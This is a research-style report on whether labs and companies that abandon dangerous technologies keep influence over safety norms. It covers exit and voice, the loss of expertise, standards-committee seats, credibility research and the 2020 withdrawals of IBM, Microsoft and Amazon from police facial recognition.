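# Does a lab that abandons dangerous research lose its influence over the field?

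## The question and how influence can be measured

Companies and laboratories sometimes drop a product or a line of research and cite its danger as the reason. Others in the field often share the worry but continue. They argue that the rules for the technology are still unwritten, and that if careful developers leave, less careful ones will write them. People have had this dispute over facial recognition, experiments on dangerous viruses and software for breaking into computers, and they are now having it over artificial intelligence (AI).

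In a made-up example, two companies sell the same surveillance software, and the managers of both come to think that customers will abuse it. The first company stops selling it and tells a legislature why. The second keeps its customers and sends engineers to argue for limits on use in the committee that drafts the technical standard. Five years later the country has a law with some limits in it. Each company can claim credit for the law, though quite possibly neither had much influence on it.

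In this report, influence means a demonstrable effect on the rules, standards or accepted practices that others in a field follow. The report looks at influence on safety norms, meaning the laws, technical standards, funding conditions and shared practices that limit how people develop or use a dangerous capability. Whether leaving is morally right is a separate question. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark 2021) examines the letters and op-eds in which US officials explained their resignations from the first Trump administration. Some wanted to avoid taking part in abuses, some wanted to distance themselves from policies they found repugnant, and some had concluded that staying was futile. A person or company can leave for any of these reasons without changing the rules that others follow.

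### The argument for staying

As a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. People with current expertise in a technology write its rules, or at least supply the drafts that others sign.
2. Only organizations that do the work keep that expertise.
3. When a careful organization leaves, a less careful one takes its place.

It follows that a careful organization weakens the field's safety norms by leaving. The AI company Anthropic uses a version of this argument to justify building models it considers risky. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the more general question of how well-meaning companies might use a technological lead to set norms for everyone else.

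All three premises have to hold. Research supports the one about expertise. Scholars of organizations use the term absorptive capacity for the ability to recognize, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, and that ability depends on what an organization already knows. The premise about replacement is imprecise because it covers both the market and standards committees. A rival may take over the departing company's customers within a month while its committee seat stays empty or goes to a university engineer who is stricter than the company was.

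Clark collects several examples of commentators making the replacement argument about government service after the 2016 US election. The columnist Ross Douthat argued that responsible people had a duty to accept appointments, and the lawyer Susan Hennessey warned that it would make nobody safer to "stay home to satisfy ideals of personal integrity."

The chain also omits the premise that the careful organization will use its position to push for stricter norms and will have room to do so. The legal ethicist David Luban, whose work Clark discusses, coined the term "desk mitigator" for an official who uses a post to temper awful policies. Luban adds that such a person can be effective only where the workplace tolerates resistance. A company on a committee is in much the same position. If the other members want a weak standard and have the votes, its expertise gives it little influence.

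*How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) is the best-known account of how insiders lose room to dissent. James Thomson wrote it after five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He described officials who doubted the war but gave way on each issue so that they would remain "effective" on later ones, and he called this the effectiveness trap. George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, did object, and his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate. They occasionally asked for his view, felt that they had given the other side a full hearing, and went on escalating. Doubters were also asked to calm critics outside the government because they were thought to be good at it, and one of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his working days doing so. This is one insider's recollection of one government, so it can't be used to estimate how common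 the trap is. But it illustrates a drawback that arguments for staying in a field tend to omit, which is that a careful company's presence can reassure outsiders who would otherwise have pressed for rules.

### The argument for leaving

The case for leaving is less of a chain. It rests on three claims that stand or fall separately.

Giving up a benefit makes a warning believable. If a company sells a product while calling it dangerous, people can reply that it doesn't really believe that. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, starts from the general problem that a speaker cannot credibly share private information when listeners can see that she has a motive to mislead them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, describes one way around this problem, which is for a government or company to make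 a pledge that would bring it political, reputational or financial harm if broken. Leaving a business is a little different because the company loses sales immediately. Unless it also publicly promises to stay out, it faces no additional penalty for returning when the market improves.

Some evidence supports the idea that making a sacrifice makes people more persuasive. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices* cites studies in which people rated climate scientists with a small carbon footprint as more credible than those with a large one, and said they were more willing to consider changing their own habits. In these studies, however, members of the public were judging individuals. A regulator judging a company will probably want to know first how much money it was making from the product it gave up.

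Another claim is that participation creates an interest in weak rules. This is usually right, because a company that earns its living from a capability loses money from every restriction on it, and its experts tend to find reasons why a given restriction is unworkable. But a large company may welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so participation reliably creates only an interest in rules that suit the participant.

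The remaining claim is that much rule-making needs no hands-on work. A legislature can decide who may buy a product, or which uses require a court's permission, without knowing how to build it. Setting a permissible error rate or defining which experiments count as dangerous takes much more knowledge. So both arguments may be right, but about different rules. A company that leaves could easily become both more credible and less well informed, and which change matters more will depend on what the rule-writers need from it.

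### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how firms, associations and states find out that they are getting worse. Some customers or members leave, which he called exit, and others stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is usually easy for the person leaving, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. Voice takes time and effort, but managers can learn from it what the problem is.

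Managers listen more closely to a member who could leave, so the threat of exit strengthens voice. Once the member leaves, managers tend to stop listening, and if the people who care most about quality leave first, the organization loses its best critics.

Hirschman's theory needs some adjusting here, because his members leave an organization, while a company that gives up a technology leaves a field. A member who has resigned no longer speaks at meetings, but a company that has stopped selling a product can still testify, publish and lobby, so it may keep its voice after exit. Its threat to leave is weaker than a member's, because its rivals would gain its customers. The threat works only on those who would lose something if the company left, such as a government that depends on its product.

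Clark finds that acting together is most clearly powerful when a group of powerful officials threaten to resign at once to deter an abuse. By the same logic, if the few capable suppliers of a technology all threatened to leave together, the buyer would have no replacement, and the third premise of the argument for staying would fail.

Timing probably matters too. Benjamin Wittes, one of the commentators in Clark's review, thought that resigning over a specific illegal order was far more powerful than resigning in anticipation of abuse. Another, the former State Department official Eliot Cohen, at first advised people to join the administration but keep a signed, undated resignation letter in their desk. He withdrew the advice five days later. Such a letter is a way of making Hirschman's threat to leave, but it is useful only if the official knows what would make him resign.

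### What counts as leaving

News reports use "quit" for several different decisions. Strictly, an exit is an organization's decision to end its own research, development or sales in an area. A partial exit ends some uses, customers or products while related work continues. A pause is a stop that the organization announces as temporary or conditional. Withholding means building a capability but not releasing it, or releasing it only to chosen users. Re-entry is a return after an exit or a pause.

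Some of these decisions test the argument for staying much better than others. A company that withholds a system has still built it, and its engineers know as much as anyone's. If that company keeps its influence, we can't conclude anything about companies that have stopped doing the work. Partial exits are also weak tests, though less so, because the team that built the abandoned product often moves to a related one. Only a full exit that lasts long enough for the company's knowledge to become outdated really tests the second premise, and such exits are rarer than headlines suggest.

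They also differ as warnings. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* proposes asking how hard any signal of good intent is to fake, that is, to send without taking the action behind it. Customers can see whether a product is still on sale, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can see whether it has really paused its research, or what its staff do with a system they have decided not to release.

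### Expertise, seats, credibility and the norm itself

An organization can influence rules through its knowledge, its position and its credibility. After a lab abandons a line of research, one of these can grow while another shrinks, so they need to be measured separately.

Expertise can be measured by whether an organization still employs people who can follow the field's newest work, and whether others still ask them to test or review it. A seat is a formal place in a body that writes or advises on rules, such as a standards committee, an expert panel or a negotiating delegation. Membership and witness lists are often public, so seats are the easiest of the three to count and therefore easy to overrate.

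Credibility, the readiness of regulators, peers and the public to believe what an organization says about a risk, is the hardest to measure. *Credibility and advocacy in conservation science* cites research that divides it into expertise, goodwill and trustworthiness, so a lab that abandons dangerous research could lose credibility for expertise while gaining it for goodwill. The same article reports a finding by Rhee and Fiss that suggests goodwill has an effect of its own. Organizations became less inclined to take up a risky activity when the people promoting it seemed to lack goodwill.

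Credibility also depends on the audience. *Advocacy* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates a scientist's credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who alone can judge the research. It cites evidence that suggests climate scientists can argue for widely accepted policies without losing the public's trust. Their colleagues may take a different view. Similarly, a company that leaves a field could gain credibility with newspaper readers and lose it with the engineers on a drafting committee.

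An organization's experts, seats and good name are means of influence, and it can keep all three without changing anything. The outcome is a changed norm, meaning a law, standard, funding condition or practice that others now follow and that limits the dangerous capability more or less than before.

### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of an organization's exit on a field's norms is the difference between the norms that followed and those that would have followed had it stayed. Nobody observes the latter, so a change in norms after an exit doesn't show that the exit caused it. If a company leaves and a stricter law passes, a scandal may have caused both, in which case the law would have passed anyway. If norms weaken after a company leaves, they might have weakened further had it stayed, or they might have held firm.

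Thomson ran into this problem in his own argument. He described how Ball's colleagues neutralized him, then conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. That possibility counts against his thesis, and he had no way to determine whether it was true.

Claims that an organization gained influence by staying also require a comparison with what would have happened if it had left. When a company says it talked a committee out of a worse rule, the claim concerns a draft that was never adopted, and often rests on conversations that no outsider heard. The available evidence reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Rule-writers sometimes cite a company's exit as a reason for a rule or adopt a company's wording. Dates can rule out a supposed cause that came too late. Competitors that made the opposite choice, and neighboring places or fields where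 nobody left, give a rough idea of what would have happened anyway.

### Which exits anyone hears about

The record of exits is also skewed, because people can study only the ones they know about. Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008) provides rare evidence of exits that outsiders would usually miss. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of National Institutes of Health research grants, most of them on sexual behavior, and the agency soon received a list naming many more. It defended every grant and withdrew no money. Kempner later surveyed the 162 scientists involved. Of the 82 who answered, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and another 7% had recast their work to make it less sensitive. The survey shows that a line of research can stop with almost no outward sign except that scientists don't submit applications. It doesn't measure how often people abandon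 hazardous work, because these scientists feared political trouble and did not think their research was dangerous.

Resignations follow a similar pattern. According to Time's review of *Resignation in Protest*, a book by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, senior American officials tend to leave without explaining why, while their British counterparts often leave noisily. *When Outside Directors Resign* summarizes a study of company boards by Michael Dewally and Sarah Peck, who found that directors who left quietly were more often retirees or much older executives than those who announced their departure. An organization that publicizes its exit has usually decided to make a point and has the means to get a hearing, so publicized exits probably look more influential than exits in general are.

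Another bias arises because companies choose which businesses to leave. They tend to give up those in which they were weak, and citing principle looks better than admitting poor sales. A weak firm loses little by leaving, so its exit is little evidence of principle and a poor guide to what a market leader would lose. If nobody consults the firm afterwards, it may have had no influence to begin with. Judging any exit therefore requires some idea of the organization's position just before it left.

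### Why these four fields

Facial recognition, dangerous biology, hacking tools and AI can be compared because in each field some organizations stopped or held back, citing the danger, while others carried on, and the people making rules left documents behind. The fields also differ in ways that affect the argument for staying. Lawmakers write many of the rules on facial recognition. Research funders and scientific panels set many of those for biology, as do diplomats for hacking tools when they negotiate export controls. In AI, the companies' own policies still matter a lot. Replacement also differs between fields. A software vendor's customers can switch to a rival, but a scientist who gives up an experiment may have no customers, and somebody else might or might not pursue the question.

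The choice of fields is also biased, because all four are known for people who publicly left or held back. AI has the shortest record and the fewest settled rules of the four, and it is the field where companies now rely most on the argument for staying.

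## What research on organizations says about losing expertise and committee seats

The argument for continuing dangerous research assumes that an organization that stops soon loses its expertise and, with it, its seats on committees. Management scholars, economists and sociologists have studied both kinds of loss, though mostly in organizations that had no moral reason to stop their work.

### How expertise fades

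Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the idea of absorptive capacity in *Absorptive Capacity*. They argued that research produces new findings and also keeps a company's staff able to understand other people's findings.

In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may end up in what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. The firm first misreads signals about the field's prospects. Nobody on staff can tell which later results matter, so its managers tend to keep the view they held when they stopped investing. Then catching up becomes more expensive. New knowledge builds on old, so the firm also has to pay for the years it skipped, and it may rationally decline to do so even after its managers notice what they have missed. Cohen and Levinthal quote Robert Reich's worry about Monsanto, which had given up a method of making silicon. Reich thought that a company once off the "technological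 escalator" would struggle to get back on.

Because it misreads signals, a lab that left over a danger understands that danger only as it was when it left. It may keep warning about a problem that others have since fixed, or overlook a worse one, and its staff would have trouble noticing either mistake.

Lockout is an extreme case, however, and Cohen and Levinthal argued for it from theory. Their statistical tests examined how much firms spend on research under different conditions, not what happened to firms that quit. Their model also implies that the loss varies by subject. A firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to keep up when outsiders can follow new findings without special training, but it adds a great deal when the findings are complex and were produced for other people's purposes.

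A company could try to hire the expertise back. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that this works well, because much of what a new recruit needs to know is specific to the firm and people learn it only by working there. But they were writing about expertise that a firm must combine with its other activities. A company that only wants someone to find mistakes in a draft standard needs far less firm-specific knowledge, so hiring may work better for remaining a capable adviser than for re-entering the business.

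Firms also lose knowledge they once had. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated how fast this happened at Lockheed while it was building the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft workers get quicker with practice, but the labor Lockheed needed for each plane rose again after output fell in the 1970s. Economists had usually measured a plant's experience by the total number of planes it had built, which fit this pattern poorly. Benkard instead let experience shrink over time, and estimated that about 96% of it remained from one month to the next, or about 61% after a year.

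If a plant with this rate of loss stopped work completely, it would have 61% of its experience left after one year, 37% after two and 23% after three. Its productivity would fall by less. If every doubling of experience cuts the labor per plane by 20%, a traditional rule of thumb for aircraft, the plant would need about 17% more labor per plane after a one-year stop and about 60% more after three years. It could still build airliners, but more slowly and at greater cost.

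The 61% doesn't apply directly to a research lab. A factory's skill is spread across thousands of workers, many of whom leave when output drops, whereas a lab may keep its few best people on related projects. But a research field changes more from year to year than an airliner's design does, so researchers can fall behind even if they forget nothing.

Some knowledge disappears because nobody wrote it down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this risk for nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and compared several countries' bomb programs. They argued that the textbook physics would survive a halt in weapons work, but that designers also depend on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment people pass on by working together. If design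 stopped for about two generations, that knowledge might vanish, and anyone who wanted a bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it.

Their strongest evidence comes from attempts to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, write that Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. The Soviets were delayed partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of unwritten design knowledge. But the number of people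 who have such knowledge can be very small. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers remained in 1995, and the number was shrinking as they retired.

The two sociologists also described limits to their argument. Anyone starting again would have a good idea of how hard the task is. Useful skills would survive in neighboring work such as civilian nuclear power, and a crude weapon might not require the full set of skills. The point about neighboring work matters most for companies, because a company that drops one product usually goes on making something similar.

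### Whether judging a danger takes a builder's knowledge

An organization that has left a field needs to know enough to advise the people who write the rules, which may take different knowledge from building the product. For example, in the early days of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, physicists had to judge the danger before anyone had built a bomb.

In 1942 Edward Teller speculated that an atomic explosion might set off runaway fusion in atmospheric nitrogen and extinguish all life. As MacKenzie recounts, the leading physicists involved found this implausible, and detailed calculations from well-established physics supported them. They also worked out that a bomb could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive, whereas George Kistiakowski, a Harvard chemist, had argued that it would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical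 weapon. Judging how much harm the bomb could do therefore required the right scientific training, but no experience of making one.

The same physicists badly misjudged how hard the job would be. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in May 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first building plans had room for six theorists and twelve experimentalists with their assistants. Less than three years after those plans were enlarged, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In 1944 the laboratory also discovered that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that gave off far more stray neutrons than expected, so it had to abandon one of its bomb designs.

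This is a single case, but it suggests which questions an organization can still answer after it has left. People with sound general knowledge may be able to estimate how much damage a technology could do, but they are much less reliable on how soon somebody will develop it, how many people that will take, or where a particular design will fail. An estimate of the damage may be enough to decide on a ban, but not to design a safety test.

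People with hands-on knowledge don't always agree. When pressure to end nuclear testing grew in the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory argued that tests had to continue because nobody could otherwise be sure aging weapons would work. Tests were the laboratory's main product, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the only person inside the laboratory to dissent publicly, argued in a report for Congress that experienced designers' judgment and the remanufacture of weapons could ensure reliability instead of testing.

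Both sides of the larger dispute can cite this episode. Kidder could contradict the laboratory with authority because he had designed weapons, which supports the view that rule-writers need people with experience. But the organization with the most experience also had a strong reason to oppose the limit. Kidder's proposal also would work only for a limited time, since it relied on designers who had developed their judgment during the years of testing.

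### How firms gain and lose standing on committees

Expertise is of little use on a committee if the other members won't negotiate with the person who has it. Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Social Capital for Hire?*, studied this aspect of influence in the Telecommunications Industry Association, where firms negotiated US standards for mobile phones. They used attendance lists covering 2,187 people at 936 meetings between 1991 and 2000, most of which lasted about a week. Each member firm had one vote, however many engineers it sent. The final analysis covered 186 firms and 301 job moves between firms. They found about half of the moves in the attendance lists and the rest in patent records.

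Dokko and Rosenkopf measured a firm's influence by counting the draft documents its employees edited, because the editor is typically the author and controls the text. They also counted the formal projects containing technology covered by the firm's patents, since a firm can earn royalties when a standard requires its invention. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.16), so firms that edited many drafts did not necessarily get many of their inventions into the standards.

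They also scored firms on how often their representatives attended meetings with those of other firms, setting the best-connected firm each year at 100. Firms that hired well-connected people became better connected and later had more influence by both measures. They estimated that each additional point was associated with about 3% more projects containing a firm's patents and 6% to 10% more editorships. The analysis controlled for the number of patents that recruits held, so the benefit doesn't seem to come only from their technical skill. Recruits made less difference at firms that already sent several people to the same meetings.

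Losing people had no simple effect on a firm's influence. Dokko and Rosenkopf then tested whether the effect depended on the firm changing its strategy, which they measured by counting the subcommittees it had stopped attending since the previous year. AirTouch Cellular, for example, attended three in 1996 and dropped one of them in 1997. Firms dropped at least one subcommittee in about a fifth of the yearly observations. When a firm was dropping subcommittees, losing well-connected people did less harm to its editorships than it otherwise would have, but more harm to the number of projects containing its patents.

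To explain the patent result, Dokko and Rosenkopf tentatively suggest that former employees can help an old employer by reassuring their new colleagues about its patents, but may become less useful in this way once the old employer has turned to something else. If that is right, a company can keep some influence through its alumni when staff leave in the ordinary course of business, but less when they leave because it has changed direction, as they would when a lab leaves a field.

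In the study's regressions, firms that dropped more subcommittees tended to have more projects containing their patents afterwards and, in one version of the analysis, fewer editorships. Only a firm that sits on many subcommittees can drop many, so the pattern may just reflect which firms were active in the first place, and it doesn't show that leaving committees helps.

The finding most relevant to exits is that an editor at this association who changes employer keeps the post. People who changed employers were also more likely to be editors than people who stayed (6.3% versus 2.7%). So if a lab closes a team and an engineer who serves as an editor joins a competitor, the competitor may gain the editorship too. The lab would lose influence, but the same person would still draft the committee's text, which weakens the claim that less careful people take over when a careful organization leaves.

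How much that helps depends on what the new employer wants. One representative told Dokko and Rosenkopf that people in side negotiations would often disown their official position, saying "it's just what the company that pays my salary tells me to do."

A company that has left the market might try to keep its committee seat. US standards bodies of this kind admit any firm with a direct and material interest in the technology, which a former seller may find harder to show. Outsiders who are admitted tend not to do much of the work. Government agencies, consultants and two universities were on the attendance lists, but they participated sporadically and mostly on nontechnical matters. However, Dokko and Rosenkopf's results held when they controlled for whether a firm was a service provider, the type of company with the most bargaining power as a customer. They concluded that a firm with little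 market power might still have influence through its relationships.

Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that a firm's connections with others affected its decisions to support wireless committees. They argued that committee work also gives firms information and access to research that complements their own. A company that gives up its seat therefore loses a way of following the field, which would presumably make lockout more likely.

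All of this evidence comes from commercial compatibility standards, which differ from safety rules. Phone companies need a common standard because their equipment has to work together, so they argue about which one to adopt. A safety rule may burden every member, and some would prefer no rule at all. A count of patented inventions would be a poor measure of influence over such a rule. Editorships may be a better one, for instance in the bodies that write technical standards for face recognition. The study also followed people only from firm to firm, so it can't show what happens when an engineer leaves for a university or a regulator. Dropping a subcommittee is also a much smaller step for a firm than leaving its field.

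### Whether giving something up makes a speaker more believable

Psychologists have tested whether people trust a speaker more when he argues against his own interest. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students all received the same speech, in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he favored environmental causes or was speaking to environmentalists. The first group, who had reason to expect the opposite message, thought the candidate less biased and found him more persuasive. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as a prosecutor, or more so, when he argued for stronger ones.

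These experiments recorded what people thought just after meeting an unfamiliar speaker. A regulator who has dealt with a company for years knows much more about it, so the effect on regulators could easily be smaller.

A source's credibility also depends on who is listening. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) had people estimate the value of used cars from several sources' opinions. They argued that credibility has at least three components, which are the source's expertise, the source's bias and the judge's point of view. People who identified with the seller gave more weight to the high estimate. A legislator who already wants a ban may find a company that quit very convincing, while one who sympathizes with the industry may prefer to hear from the companies that stayed.

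*When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) distinguishes bias from dishonesty. Engineers at a company that still sells the product may sincerely believe that a proposed limit is unworkable. Other committee members can accept their sincerity and still discount their opinion because of where they work. Leaving the business should reduce that problem, but it also creates a new bias, because the company would like events to prove its decision right.

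A bigger problem with using this research to argue for exit is that the speakers in the experiments seemed to be arguing against an interest they still had. Once a company has stopped selling a product, a ban on that product doesn't hurt its sales and may even hurt its competitors. The company made its sacrifice when it left, and its later calls for strict rules don't add to that sacrifice. By this logic, the most believable advocate of a strict limit would be a company that still sells the product and asks for a rule that will reduce its own sales. This favors staying, but only for companies that ask for such rules.

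Lockout can make an organization's promise to stay out of a market more credible, even though the same loss of expertise makes its technical advice less useful. If a company could return within a month, others have little reason to believe its promise. They have more reason if it has let its specialists go and fallen years behind, because returning would be expensive. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies similar reasoning to states and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament harder to reverse.

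### What this predicts for an organization that leaves

If these findings carry over to safety norms, an organization is probably most able to change a rule soon after it leaves. Its staff still know the current technology, their committee colleagues still know them, and its sacrifice is recent. The aircraft figures can't show how long this lasts in another field, but in a fast-moving one it is probably a few years. After that, rule-writers will probably consult it less on technical details, even if journalists keep quoting it.

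The company's influence should decline more slowly over rules about who may buy a technology or what they may use it for. It should also decline more slowly after a partial exit, because related work preserves much of the relevant knowledge and gives the company a reason to keep attending meetings. After a full exit, a lot depends on where the specialists go. If they join competitors, they may take their committee posts with them, and the field's rules could stay as careful as before even though their old employer no longer helps write them.

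The prediction about technical rules is the easiest to prove wrong. It would be wrong if an organization left a fast-moving field completely, hired no new specialists, and was still shaping the details of technical standards five years later.

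## IBM, Microsoft and Amazon withdraw from police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American technology companies cut back their sales of facial recognition within four days. IBM announced on June 8 that it had left the business. Amazon suspended police use of its service on June 10, and on June 11 Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law on it.

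If a company has the most influence just after it leaves a field, and keeps it longest over rules about who may use a technology, IBM was well placed that summer. In September it asked the US government for such a rule, which would limit which foreign buyers could get facial recognition from American firms. Microsoft had helped shape a state law a few months earlier, while still selling the technology, so the two companies allow a rough comparison of leaving with staying.

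### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

A face recognition program turns each photograph of a face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the program reports a match.

In one-to-one matching, or verification, the program makes a single comparison to check that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. In one-to-many matching, or identification, the program compares a face with every picture in a database and returns the most likely matches. Police use this when they have a security camera image but no name, and they can do it without the person's knowledge.

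A one-to-many search compares one face with every face in a database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to his face has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. But if police search a database of a million people for a man who isn't in it, the program returns one innocent person on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The police can raise the similarity score required for a match, but then the program will miss more of the people who really are in the database.

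### What each company stopped

IBM (2020) told members of Congress in a letter that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also condemned the use of any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use it. Most of his specific requests to Congress concerned police misconduct. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), IBM would stop marketing, selling and updating the products but would support existing clients as needed. It had made the decision over months and had already told customers. George Floyd had died two weeks earlier, so IBM must have begun to consider leaving before the protests.

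A news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020) said that IBM would also end its research and development, which went further than the letter. That would make the decision a full exit, but the words "general purpose" allowed for other work. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £54.7 million from the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officers match fingerprints and faces. IBM replied that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment and that the platform couldn't process video, so it couldn't be used to find a face in a crowd.

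IBM may be right if the letter is read literally, since a system built for one government is not a general-purpose product. However, checking a suspect's picture against a database is one-to-many matching, whether or not the picture comes from a live camera. People who read the letter as a promise to leave the field could reasonably call the contract a return to it.

Microsoft's withdrawal in 2020 was more limited than the headlines suggested. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was not selling facial recognition to US police departments and would not until there was a national law grounded in human rights. A year earlier he had described turning down a California agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. His 2020 promise mentioned only police departments, which left open sales to federal agencies. Days later the American Civil Liberties Union published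 emails in which Microsoft staff had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

Microsoft later restricted the product itself. In June 2022 it began to withdraw features meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from a picture. It also made customers apply for access to face recognition and explain how they would use it. In 2024 it barred US police departments from using its separate Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. It kept selling face matching to approved customers throughout this period.

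Of the three companies, only Amazon had a well-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used its image-analysis service, Rekognition. Amazon suspended police use for a year and said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Organizations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service. Congress passed no rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice. Under Amazon's service terms, the suspension covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, so they can still use Rekognition's other features.

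IBM announced an exit that turned out to be partial, while Microsoft and Amazon paused sales only to police and kept their products and engineers. Amazon set no end date, and Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for, so under the companies' announced terms both pauses would still apply in 2026.

Less careful suppliers were already selling facial recognition to American police before IBM left the market, so IBM would hardly have kept them out by staying. This weakens the argument for staying in this case, which is that such suppliers will replace a careful one that leaves. Police forces bought much of their facial recognition from less famous specialists, such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France. Clearview AI, a start-up with its own database of photographs from the web, was also selling to them. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search on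 a state system that used algorithms from NEC and an American firm, Rank One Computing.

### Expertise and the government's tests

The best public measure of technical skill in facial recognition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the results. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the tests are meant to help the government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology. NIST has split the program, known for years as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, into one set of tests for verifying and identifying people and another for other kinds of image analysis.

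In 2018 NIST tested 127 one-to-many algorithms, and Microsoft led. The best software failed in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. When NIST next reported on one-to-many matching, in September 2019, NEC had moved ahead on many measures.

Microsoft therefore lost its lead in about a year, while it was still developing and selling the technology. If it has slipped further since 2020, its pause on police sales is not the obvious explanation. The company kept its face recognition team and most of its potential customers, so it still had strong reasons to keep up with new research, which makes its case a poor test of whether leaving a field destroys expertise.

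IBM and Amazon are even harder to judge from these tests because neither had taken part before its withdrawal, so neither had a ranking to lose. Amazon said that its cloud service did not suit a test in which developers hand over software for NIST to run. IBM is the company that might have fallen into lockout, if it really did stop its research. But its contract with the Home Office suggests that it could still put together a working system three years later. It may have used another firm's matching software, which would require much less knowledge of the algorithms.

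The tests also bear on another premise of the argument for staying, that only organizations that do the work know enough to write the rules. NIST doesn't sell facial recognition, but its staff have tested it since the 1990s. In December 2019 they published a study of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. They found that most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

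Academic researchers had already found something similar with far fewer resources. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing sex is a different task from recognizing a face, but the study did a lot to make bias a public issue. Buolamwini and Gebru needed access to the companies' products and a good set of test photographs, but they didn't have to build a rival product.

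Early nuclear physicists could estimate the damage a bomb would do without having made one, but were much worse at foreseeing where a design would fail. Facial recognition seems to be easier for outsiders to assess, because they can find a program's failures by running it on enough photographs, though they still need developers to let them. A company that leaves the business could in principle do this testing, and IBM had made a start. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* reports that early in 2019 the company released a very large data set to help developers assess and improve the fairness of their algorithms. If IBM ended its research along with its sales, it gave up the work that would have kept it most useful to people writing technical rules.

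### Seats on biometrics committees

A committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37 develops international standards for biometrics, the identification of people by their faces, fingerprints and other physical features. Its members are national standards bodies, so companies can't join directly. An American company works through the US counterpart, INCITS M1, which prepares the country's positions. The standards cover technical matters, such as the format of a stored face image and how to measure an error rate. One published in 2024 covers how to measure differences in performance between demographic groups, the problem critics had attacked IBM, Microsoft and Amazon for.

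It is unknown whether withdrawing led any of the three companies to lose seats on the committees that matter most for technical rules. Finding out would require comparing M1's member lists and SC 37's lists of officers and editors from before and after June 2020. The lists would need careful reading, because a company's name could disappear while the same engineer went on drafting the standard. In the wireless standards study, editors who changed employers kept their posts.

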